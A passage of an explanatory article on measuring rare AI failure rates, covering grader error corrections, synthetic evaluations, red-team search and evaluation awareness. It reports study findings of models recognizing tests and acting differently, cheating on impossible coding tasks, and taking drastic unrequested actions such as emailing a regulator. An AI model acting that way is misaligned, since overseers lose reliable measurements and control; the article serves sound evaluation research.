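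Evaluators can also bias the estimate by changing the scores after seeing the labels. Suppose an evaluator finds 13 flagged failures and one unflagged failure, then adjusts the classifier so that it flags the last one too. Giving that failure the weight of a flagged case would cut the estimate from about 2.0 to 0.84 per 10,000. Evaluators can still use earlier labels to update the scores, as long as the update affects only later draws and each case keeps the weight it had when it was drawn. This requires storing each case's selection probability at the time of the draw, because it can't be recovered from the updated scores. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that, under mild conditions, estimates from such a procedure converge to the true value.

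## Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Reweighting corrects for how the evaluator chose the cases, but not for wrong labels. People can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so the grader is usually a language model. When the behavior is rare, even a grader that is right 99.9% of the time can make the estimated rate many times too high.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate examines all 10 million conversations in the invented population. It flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and 9,999 of the 9,999,000 clean conversations. The reported rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false.

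A grader that caught every failure would report almost the same rate, 0.110%. Halving the false positive rate would lower it to 0.059%. Dobi and colleagues give the general formula. If *p* is the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then:

relative error of the reported rate = *f*/*p* − (1 − *s* + *f*)

Missed cases can lower the reported rate by at most 100%, but false positives raise it by about *f*/*p*, which grows without limit as the behavior becomes rarer. Pinterest therefore tunes its grading prompts to minimize false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

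The same mistakes can be harmless when the behavior is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that caught 82.5% of vulnerable add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe ones. Correcting for both errors changed the estimated share of vulnerable add-ons only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the misses and false alarms nearly canceled out. If the behavior occurred in 1 of every 10,000 cases, a classifier with the same error rates would report about 5.8%.

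*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) treats a false positive rate of up to 1.5% as negligible next to a measured rate of 10.9%, and reads the measured rate as a lower bound because its grader mostly erred by missing cases. That is defensible at 10.9%, although false positives could make up about an eighth of the total. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a 1.5% false positive rate would produce about 150 false positives for every true case.

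### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows both error rates, recovering the true rate takes a few lines of algebra. The measured rate *m* consists of the failures the grader catches and the clean cases it wrongly flags:

*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *m* − *f* = (*s* − *f*) × *p*, and therefore:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the invented population, it gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.01%, the true rate.

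The correction is weak because its numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the evaluator estimated the false positive rate by having people check 10,000 clean conversations, and the grader had wrongly flagged 10 of them. With 9 errors instead of 10, the corrected rate would be 0.021%, and with 11 it would be slightly negative. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.048% to 0.184%, so the corrected rate could lie anywhere from zero to about 0.07%, seven times the true rate.

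Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build confidence intervals that include this uncertainty. If the grader labels *n* cases, and people also label *n*₀ clean cases and *n*₁ failures to calibrate it, then:

variance ≈ [*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *p*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁] / (*s* − *f*)²

Errors in the sensitivity hardly matter because the factor *p*² is tiny. With 10,000 clean cases and 100 failures, uncertainty about the false positive rate adds a standard error of 3.5 per 10,000, while uncertainty about the sensitivity adds 0.03 per 10,000. Under the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive, the evaluator would label about 92 clean cases for every failure.

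Even with the best allocation, estimating the true rate to within 10% would require about 12 million verified clean conversations, more than the population contains. Ignoring the grader and having people label a random million conversations would be just as precise.

Lee and colleagues work out when correcting a grader's results gives a better estimate than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. For rare behavior, their condition simplifies to roughly *f* < *s*(2*s* − 1) × *p*, where *f* is the grader's false positive rate, *s* is its sensitivity and *p* is the prevalence of the behavior. A grader with 90% sensitivity therefore needs a false positive rate below 72% of the prevalence, or about 1 in 14,000 here. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models answered better, and none met the condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

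*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to stabilize the correction by estimating the true rate and both error rates together, while keeping the error rates within ranges suggested by the human labels. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike, and by up to about 30% when cases were also grouped by the grader's confidence. Those gains are useful for common behavior, but small when the behavior is so rare that the standard error is several times the true rate.

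### When to correct

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate because the Rogan-Gladen correction adds noise. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect.

In the invented population, the false positive rate is 92% of the measured rate, so the uncorrected figure is unusable. With 90% sensitivity, an uncorrected figure would be acceptable under the rule only if the false positive rate were below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 clean conversations with no false alarms.

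*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within authorized limits, uses a grader that flags too many violations. Its main results are the violations that software can verify and an uncorrected total that adds the grader's findings. It reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, which lets readers see how much the results depend on the correction. This seems wise when the calibration set is small.

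### Regrading the alarms

A cheaper remedy is to have people check the alarms. This treats the grader as a screening classifier and avoids estimating the false positive rate altogether. The earlier formula for filters, solved for the prevalence, gives:

*p* = *m* × (share of alarms that are real) / *s*

If experts check a random 1,000 of the 10,899 alarms, they will find about 83 real failures. That implies the grader caught 0.9 failures per 10,000 cases, with a relative error of about 11%. Dividing by the grader's 90% sensitivity gives a true rate of 1 per 10,000. Rogan-Gladen would need roughly 12 million clean cases to reach the same precision.

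The evaluator still needs a trustworthy figure for the grader's sensitivity, which is as hard to measure as a filter's. The experts also have to be accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, the estimate rises by about 11%.

Experts at Pinterest usually find that false alarms are content that comes close to violating policy. When the measured rate suddenly rises, Pinterest also grades the same items again, because false positives push the rate up when violations are rare. An evaluator who copies this should also recheck some ordinary days, because correcting only the high readings would pull the long-run average down.

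### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and the false positive rate. The grader labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between them in that sample corrects the total:

estimate = grader's rate overall + (human rate in the sample − grader's rate in the sample)

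In 100,000 random conversations from the invented population, people would find about 10 failures and the grader would flag about 109. The correction is −99 per 100,000, which lowers the reported failure rate from 0.109% to 0.01%. The method makes no assumptions about how the grader works, so its large-sample intervals are valid even if the grader is poor, though they will be wide.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ that determines how much the grader counts:

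estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. PPI++ chooses λ from the data to minimize the variance.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods with Rogan-Gladen for the case where people label a random sample of the same population. They prove that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible. The table applies their formulas to the invented population, with 100,000 random human labels and two graders that both have 90% sensitivity. The results are approximate because the sample contains only about 10 failures.

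| Method | Relative error, false positive rate 0.1% | Relative error, false positive rate 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 32% | 32% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 112% | 15% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 100% | 14% |
| PPI++ | 30% | 14% |

With the first grader, both standard corrections are about three times worse than ignoring the grader. PPI++ avoids this by setting λ to about 0.08, but then gains almost nothing from the 10 million model labels. With the second grader, every correction more than halves the error. The grader's false positive rate therefore matters far more than the choice among these methods, though PPI++ is the safest if the grader turns out to be bad.

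### How often the intervals contain the truth

Lee and colleagues tested Rogan-Gladen on Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred each of six models. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Chen and colleagues found the method much less useful on newer data from the same site. Their 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true rate, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide. Much of that width is probably because they had only 41 to 49 calibration cases per comparison and graders not much better than chance. PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and had close to 90% coverage. Without any correction, coverage fell to zero in some comparisons.

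These win rates are far above 1 in 10,000, and the lowest true rate in the simulations by Chen and colleagues was 10%. In a test closer to rare behavior, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026, *Pro-Active Inference*) estimated the share of fraudulent card transactions in a dataset with 223 frauds among 142,404 transactions, using labels for 2.5% of them. A random sample of that size contains about six frauds on average. Nominal 95% intervals from prediction-powered inference contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, the same as intervals from random sampling alone.

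Three methods that also used the model's predictions to choose which transactions to label did much worse, with coverage of 63%, 65% and 82%. These methods seldom selected 39 of the 223 frauds because the model had given them a fraud probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without any of these 39 frauds produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. The same problem occurs in the invented population when the sample contains no unflagged failures.

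### Calibrating on a different population

Calibration sets often contain a much higher share of failures than real traffic because evaluators want enough examples of each kind. Lee and colleagues show that this biases prediction-powered inference, which requires the average difference between human and model labels to be the same in the calibration set as in real traffic. Suppose half the calibration cases are failures, and the grader misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The grader then undercounts failures in the calibration set by 4.95 percentage points. The method adds this to the grader's estimate for real traffic and reports a prevalence of 5.1% when the true figure is 0.01%. Weighting the calibration cases back to their natural frequencies would fix this, if the evaluator knows how each case was selected.

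The Rogan-Gladen correction works even if the share of failures differs between the calibration set and the data being measured, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same, but those rates usually depend on the kind of case. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 20% of the 19,000 clean conversations about risky subjects and only 0.062% of ordinary ones. Its overall false positive rate is still 0.1%. An evaluator who calibrated it only on ordinary conversations would use 0.062% and get a corrected rate of 5.2 per 10,000. Calibrating on an equal mix of the two kinds would give a false positive rate of about 10% and a negative prevalence estimate.

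Validation cases should therefore come from the same sampling design as the measurement. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and weights those items the same way as in the main estimate. If the grader makes more mistakes on widely viewed content, the measured error rates then account for how often people view that content, which they would not do if the examples were chosen for convenience.

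Enriched test sets can also make a grader look far better than it will be in use. In a set of 500 failures and 500 clean conversations, the invented grader would raise about 450 true alarms and, on average, half a false one. More than 99% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 8% in natural traffic. The test would have a 61% chance of showing no false alarms, and by the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 0.6%, which is 60 times the prevalence.

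### When the model or the grader changes

Developers often reuse one calibration for several models to save on human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse the ranking of two models. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Rogan-Gladen with a shared calibration put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers, and dividing by *s* − *f* magnified the resulting error.

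PPI++ with separate calibration for each model got the direction of the difference right but estimated its size at 13 to 15 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* − *f* for each model, with confidence intervals, and checking whether it differs between models. A shared calibration can still mislead when models pass this check. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in *s* − *f* included zero, yet the shared calibration produced a confident estimate of a gap between two almost equally accurate models.

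When the behavior is rare, a much smaller change in the grader's error rate can distort the corrected rate. If a new model's writing style raised the grader's false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the old calibration would give a corrected rate of 3.2 per 10,000 for a model that fails as often as before. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that earlier work found graders are affected by an answer's length, its position and the family of the model that wrote it. The paper proposes adjusting the grader's confidence for many groups defined by such features at once.

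Changing the grader's prompt also invalidates its calibration. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and varied only the share of "yes" labels among the examples in the grader's prompt. Too many "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal excess of "no" examples left the grader close to human consensus. Providers also update the models behind graders, so Pinterest keeps the same model version where it can and repeats its validation after each update. In one of its policy areas, the sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer's to 4 points above.

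### A grader that missed four defects in five

Graders can also miss problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In each test conversation, a language model graded the agent and an automated gate issued a pass or fail. Human reviewers then read the transcripts. In one batch, the gate had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems the reviewers found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, but reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. Across all batches, it caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

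When the reported rate *m* is zero, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a rate of zero or below, whatever the grader's sensitivity *s*. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity can still calculate an upper bound, because *n* conversations without an alarm imply a true rate of at most about 3/(*n* × *s*). For 10,000 conversations, that is 3 per 10,000 with a grader that catches every failure and 15 per 10,000 with one that catches a fifth of them. If the sensitivity could be zero, there is no upper bound. This was the case in the batch with no alarms, where Zhang and colleagues' interval for sensitivity ran from 0% to 14%.

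The grading model detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of those notes described faults in the cart or in confirming an order. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator should therefore measure the sensitivity of the whole pipeline, up to the reported result, rather than that of the grading model.

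Zhang and colleagues also found that the gate rarely caught defects that depend on several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. They deliberately included many such cases in their test conversations, so the gate would probably catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic. The 18% is also a share of recurring problems rather than of individual conversations, so it is unsuitable as the *s* in a correction.

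### When experts disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. In the ordering study, a second reviewer who tried to refute each of 147 suspected issues confirmed only 85. Two annotators independently read another 80 conversations and agreed on 90% of them, mostly ones that both considered clean. But one found 15 defects and the other found 9, so the defect rate would be 19% or 11% depending on whose labels were used.

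Adding reviewers can reduce careless mistakes. At Pinterest, taking the majority vote of three reviewers rather than one review lowered the false positive rate, measured against expert labels, by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another. A single reviewer must therefore have had a false positive rate of at least 1.9% on the first test set. For a behavior with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, even a 1.9% rate would produce about 190 false positives for every real case. The test sets probably contained more difficult cases than ordinary traffic does, so the rate on ordinary traffic may be lower.

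Voting can't resolve an unclear definition. When the same widely viewed items keep appearing as violations, Pinterest's experts decide whether each reflects an ambiguous policy, a new kind of abuse or a grading error. If the policy is ambiguous, Pinterest clarifies it, revises the prompt and regrades some older data so that its figures remain comparable.

If experts still disagree after that, the prevalence depends on whose standard the evaluator adopts. Suppose the invented population contained another 2,000 conversations that half of the experts consider failures. The prevalence would be 1 per 10,000 if those conversations don't count as failures and 3 per 10,000 if they do. The evaluator should report both figures, because a confidence interval around either one would not reflect this disagreement.

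## Writing synthetic test inputs

Synthetic inputs are written by people or by a language model, so they don't require real conversations as sampling, filtering and reweighting do. They can supply thousands of risky scenarios, but the failure rate then depends on the choice of scenarios as well as on the model being tested.

### How synthetic evaluations work

Most synthetic evaluations follow five steps:

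1. List the situations in which the behavior could occur.
2. Generate scenarios for each situation, often with a language model playing the user.
3. Filter out scenarios that are unrealistic, repetitive or off topic.
4. Run the model being tested.
5. Grade its responses.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) presents an open-source tool that automates most of this. The evaluator describes the behavior and can add example conversations. A language model interprets the description, generates scenarios, and then plays the user and simulates any tools. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

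Petri, which Anthropic has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, is for exploration rather than measurement. An "auditor" model receives a short instruction, called a seed, and improvises a scenario over many turns. If one approach fails, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for many kinds of misbehavior.

Two systems from 2026 focus on the first two steps. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy area such as self-harm. One model divides the area into three levels of increasingly narrow topics. Another finds published documents about those topics and extracts details such as the country and the social groups affected. A template then combines the topics and details into prompts.

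In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) use comments from simulated users to test harmful-content detectors rather than chatbots. Each user's persona combines an identity (a biography, interests and favorite forums) with a harmful strategy, such as exploiting a sensitive subject to provoke people. A language model then writes that persona's comment on a real Reddit thread.

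### What the developers validated

Nobody knows how often a real model shows a trait such as flattery, so Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on Claude models that they had given ten unusual traits, one at a time, through system prompts. They generated 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with the unaltered one. Bloom clearly separated the two for every trait except self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. These results are good evidence that Bloom can distinguish a model with a strong trait from one without it, but not that its percentages match rates in real use.

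Rashid and colleagues had people check that the prompts were relevant and review 700 of the automated grader's ratings, of which 60 were wrong. That 8.6% error rate is several times the lowest failure rate they report, 1.9%. They judged the prompts by whether models failed on them more often than on other prompts, which is reasonable for finding faults but not for estimating a failure rate.

The persona study checked whether the comments were harmful, hard to detect and varied. Two language models judged about 97% of them harmful. Four detectors caught an average of 13.5% of the simulated trolling, compared with 24% and 29% in two existing collections. The study did not test whether the types of comments occur in the same proportions as in real trolling. It paired identities and strategies at random, partly to cover users with uncommon backgrounds.

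### How the generator affects the failure rate

When a model writes 1,000 risky conversations, it draws them from a distribution that nobody has specified. Correcting this by reweighting requires an estimate of how likely each conversation is in real use, which is usually unavailable. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many of its seeds could plausibly elicit a behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

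The choice of generator can change the result. In one of Bloom's tests, a model altered to grow more and more cheerful differed from the unaltered model by about 6 points with most models playing the user, but by only 1 point with GPT-5. Changing how much the evaluator model reasoned also changed the ranking of several Claude models on a test of bias toward themselves, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every configuration.

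NodeSyn's results show how far the source of the prompts matters. The table gives the share of medical questions that four unnamed models answered without any disclaimer:

| Model | Human-written prompts | Generic synthetic prompts | NodeSyn prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |

Model A failed nearly twice as often as model B on the generic prompts, but B failed about 1.6 times as often as A on the human-written ones. An evaluator with only the generic set would have chosen B, the worse model for users whose questions resemble the human-written prompts.

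Synthetic inputs may leave out some situations altogether. The persona study used a fixed list of strategies, so it can't produce a kind of trolling that isn't on the list. The generator's safety training can also leave gaps. In one setting, GPT-4o without personas refused so often that its output contained only 152 distinct words, compared with 2,152 with personas. Even with personas, models with safety training may avoid the most openly aggressive content.

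Synthetic cases can also be harder or easier than real ones. The generic medical prompts were easier than the human-written ones, and Rashid and colleagues suggest this was because they were less nuanced and more explicit. Petri's scenarios can have the same problem. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, found that in ordinary Petri audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harm was often stated openly and the model refused. In more realistic audits, where the same kind of harm was hidden in routine work, the model went along with it more often.

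### Filters that select on the outcome

An evaluator who keeps only the scenarios on which some model failed has selected on the outcome. Anthropic suggests trying draft seeds on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet that misbehave more readily, to see whether a seed can elicit anything. This is sensible for exploration, but it can change the failure rate. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the older model fails on scenario *x*, and *e*(*x*) the probability that the new one does. If the evaluator keeps the scenarios on which the older model failed once, the new model's expected failure rate is:

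rate on kept scenarios = Σ *f*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) / Σ *f*(*x*)

Suppose a filter keeps only the scenarios on which an older model failed, and that the older and new models each fail 5% of the time across all the drafts. If all scenarios are equally risky, the new model also fails 5% of the time on the kept scenarios. If both models fail half the time on the same tenth of the scenarios and never on the rest, the new model's failure rate on the kept scenarios is 50%. If the new model fails only on scenarios that the older one always handles well, that rate is zero.

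Bloom's stopping rule can have a similar effect because its simulated user continues until the behavior appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of producing the behavior, it would appear in 23% of five-turn conversations. But on the self-preference test, longer conversations tended to lower the rate because the model could back away from a biased first answer.

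Filtering for quality can also change the measured rate of a behavior. When Gupta and colleagues dropped conversations that the judge considered unrealistic, invalid or recognized as tests, the rate of self-preference rose slightly because the behavior was less common in the dropped conversations.

### How far benchmarks are from real traffic

Kaur's comparison of benchmarks with real traffic, mentioned earlier, covered AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar collection of harmful requests, and used 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words used and by meaning as represented by a neural network. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but their average similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 by words and 0.055 by meaning.

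Some of this gap is unavoidable. Harmful requests, even those taken from real traffic, would probably resemble each other more than they resemble ordinary queries. More surprisingly, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022 on measures that compare whole collections) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Agreement between them would therefore be weak evidence that either represents real use.

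Kaur notes that the real queries came only from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers write, as their designers intended. Finding out would require a large collection of real adversarial traffic. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building it more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The distances also don't show how wrong a failure rate is, because two differently worded requests can be equally risky.

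The benchmarks are also too small for many comparisons. If a new model halves a 1% failure rate, AdvBench's 520 prompts have a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement and HarmBench's 400 have an 18.7% chance. Even the largest of the eight suites that Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, has only a 59.3% chance.

A generator can easily supply the roughly 3,700 prompts per model needed for an 80% chance, but adding more prompts from the same generator doesn't make the set more like real traffic. The added prompts may also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. At one of Bloom's settings, 50 scenarios consist of five versions of each of ten distinct ideas. If results within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 scenarios would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

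### When the model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, is another possible source of bias. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own behavior and classify each as a test or real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of production conversations. The evaluations ranged from scheming scenarios to competition mathematics. The model seems to have recognized most of them by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of the misclassified production conversations involved users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed real conversations had rates within a factor of 2.6 of production on this and two other measures of awareness.

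A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily notice it while answering. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in production. These rates probably understate how often it noticed, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which the share of evaluation contexts identified when asked afterward rose from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

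To study evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. When told that it belonged to a family of models that does this, it printed the symbol on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and 14.8% of real WildChat conversations. The symbol is an imperfect label, since the original model had mentioned being evaluated in 14% of its responses to the HarmBench requests. Still, the result suggests that models recognize some safety tests less readily than exams. Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity with any method they tried.

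Even if evaluators knew exactly which tests a model recognized, they would still need to know how recognition changes its behavior. If the model recognizes a share *a* of the test cases, then:

measured rate = *a* × (failure rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (failure rate when unaware)

Suppose the synthetic cases are otherwise a perfect copy of the invented population's risky conversations, where the model fails 5% of the time. It recognizes 99% of the tests and never mistakes a real conversation for one. The measured rate could then be far too low, correct or too high:

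| Failure rate when aware | Measured rate | Compared with the true 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 100 times too low |
| 5% | 5% | Correct |
| 10% | 9.95% | About twice too high |

Experiments have found that awareness of being tested can make a model either more or less likely to carry out harmful tasks. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports the results of strengthening and weakening this awareness by altering models' internal activity. Weakening it raised the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out from 20% to 42%, but lowered QwQ's share from 36% to 29%. Strengthening it raised QwQ's share to 56%, possibly because the model was trying to please an examiner or assumed that its actions had no consequences.

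Mentioning a test does not always change a model's behavior much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that mentioning a test had little effect on open-weight reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often.

Another approach is to make tests more realistic and see whether behavior changes. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. A judge model compared each audit with real conversations and mistook the audit for the real one in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks about as often as before. Kissane and colleagues caution that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain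 that it is, or isn't, being tested.

Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor draft several versions of each message, revise them using feedback from the target model and send the most realistic one. Scores for concerning behavior rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Changes in the models' awareness of being tested could explain these results, but so could changes in the scenarios, which had also become less blunt and more gradual. Much of GPT-5.5's misbehavior in the original audits was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. Those audits provoked it with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact, and the realistic audits never combined all three.

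The 5.38% for production could also understate how test-like real risky conversations look, because it is an average over all traffic, most of which is harmless. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick the harmful ones as the tests. A model that behaves more carefully when a conversation looks like a test may therefore also be more careful in some real emergencies, which would reduce the difference between its behavior in tests and in use.

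### From a synthetic failure rate to a prevalence

A synthetic evaluation can contribute to an estimate of prevalence if it measures how often the model fails in each situation and real data shows how common those situations are:

prevalence = Σ (situation's share of traffic) × (failure rate in that situation)

In the invented population, this gives 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. If the model fails on 15% of a synthetic set, the result is 0.002 × 0.15, or 3 in 10,000, three times the true figure.

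The correction depends on why the synthetic rate is too high. Recall that 90% of the real risky conversations are about drug doses (a 3% failure rate) and 10% involve a mental health crisis (23%). Two quite different synthetic sets would both give 15%:

| | Wrong mix | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and crisis cases in the set | 40% and 60% | 90% and 10% |
| Failure rates on them | 3% and 23% | 9% and 69% |
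| Overall failure rate | 15% | 15% |
| After reweighting to the real mix | 5% | 15% |

The first set has realistic cases in the wrong proportions, so knowing the real proportions is enough to correct it. The second has the right proportions, but its cases are three times as likely to cause a failure as real ones. Correcting it requires knowing the model's failure rate on real conversations of each kind.

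Estimating the proportions is the easier task, because risky situations are far more common than failures. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 200 risky ones, enough to estimate their share of traffic with a relative error of 7%. About 20 of them would be crisis conversations, so the relative error for their share would be 22%. The labels still have to be accurate, because a classifier that wrongly marked 0.1% of ordinary conversations as risky would add about 100 false cases to the 200 real ones.

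To measure how much harder the synthetic cases are, the evaluator could replay a random sample of 500 of the real risky conversations with the same model. A failure rate near 5% would imply a correction factor of one-third, with a relative error of about 20%. But replaying those 500 conversations already gives the evaluator the failure rate that the synthetic set was meant to estimate. The factor saves work only if it also holds for later models, and it may not. OpenAI's similar conversion of hard-prompt scores was usually less accurate than replay.

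Evaluators also need real data to cover situations that nobody thought to list. If the model failed in 1 of every 100,000 conversations outside the listed situations, the true prevalence would be about 10% higher than the formula's result. Ruling this out takes a very large sample. Even if 30,000 random conversations from the rest of the traffic contained no failures, the failure rate there could still be 1 in 10,000, which is as high as the total prevalence the evaluator set out to measure.

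## Searching for inputs that cause failure

Evaluators usually finish writing a synthetic test set before they run the model on it. In an adversarial search, each response affects what they try next, so they can reach failures that a fixed set would miss. The search repeats four steps:

1. Propose an input, or a change to an earlier one.
2. Run the model on it.
3. Score how close the response came to the target behavior.
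4. Keep and revise the most promising inputs until the model fails or the budget runs out.

A person, a second language model or an optimization algorithm can propose the inputs. Developers call this kind of testing red teaming. The score needs to measure degrees of failure, because when failures are rare, a yes-or-no grade is "no" for almost every input and can't guide the search toward failures.

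A confirmed failure proves that the model can fail, and that someone with the same access can make it fail in the same number of attempts, say 300. But the failure could still be extremely rare in use. Suppose a search finds a prompt that makes the model from the invented population fail, and real users send that prompt once in a trillion conversations. At 10 million conversations a week, that is about once every 1,900 years. The search result would be the same if users sent the prompt every day. Even OpenAI's hard prompts, which came from real use, were weak predictors of rates in traffic.

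A better search doesn't fix this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) points out that the quickest way to make a system fail is to run it repeatedly on the single input most likely to cause a failure. A perfect search would therefore find one weakness and ignore the rest. Searches for driving failures have a similar problem in practice. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that an existing search method tended to keep finding the same types of failure, along with crashes that no driver could have avoided. Adding knowledge about driving to the search's score produced a wider variety of failures.

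*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) introduces a method that looks for the most likely path to a failure rather than any failure. This helps a developer decide what to fix first, but the probability of that path can be far below the total failure rate. For example, if the most likely path has a probability of 1 in a billion and 100,000 other paths are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 20,000 runs.

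### Success rates and the number of attempts

The result of a search is often an attack success rate. Despite the name, this is usually the share of goals that an attacker achieved, such as getting an answer to a particular harmful request, rather than the share of attempts that worked. If each attempt has an independent probability *e* of working, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts works is:

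1 − (1 − *e*)^*K*

This is how a 1% chance per attempt became 63% over 100 attempts in the earlier example. But the formula assumes that every goal is equally easy to achieve. The table shows three models for which a single attempt works 1% of the time on average:

| Where the successes come from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
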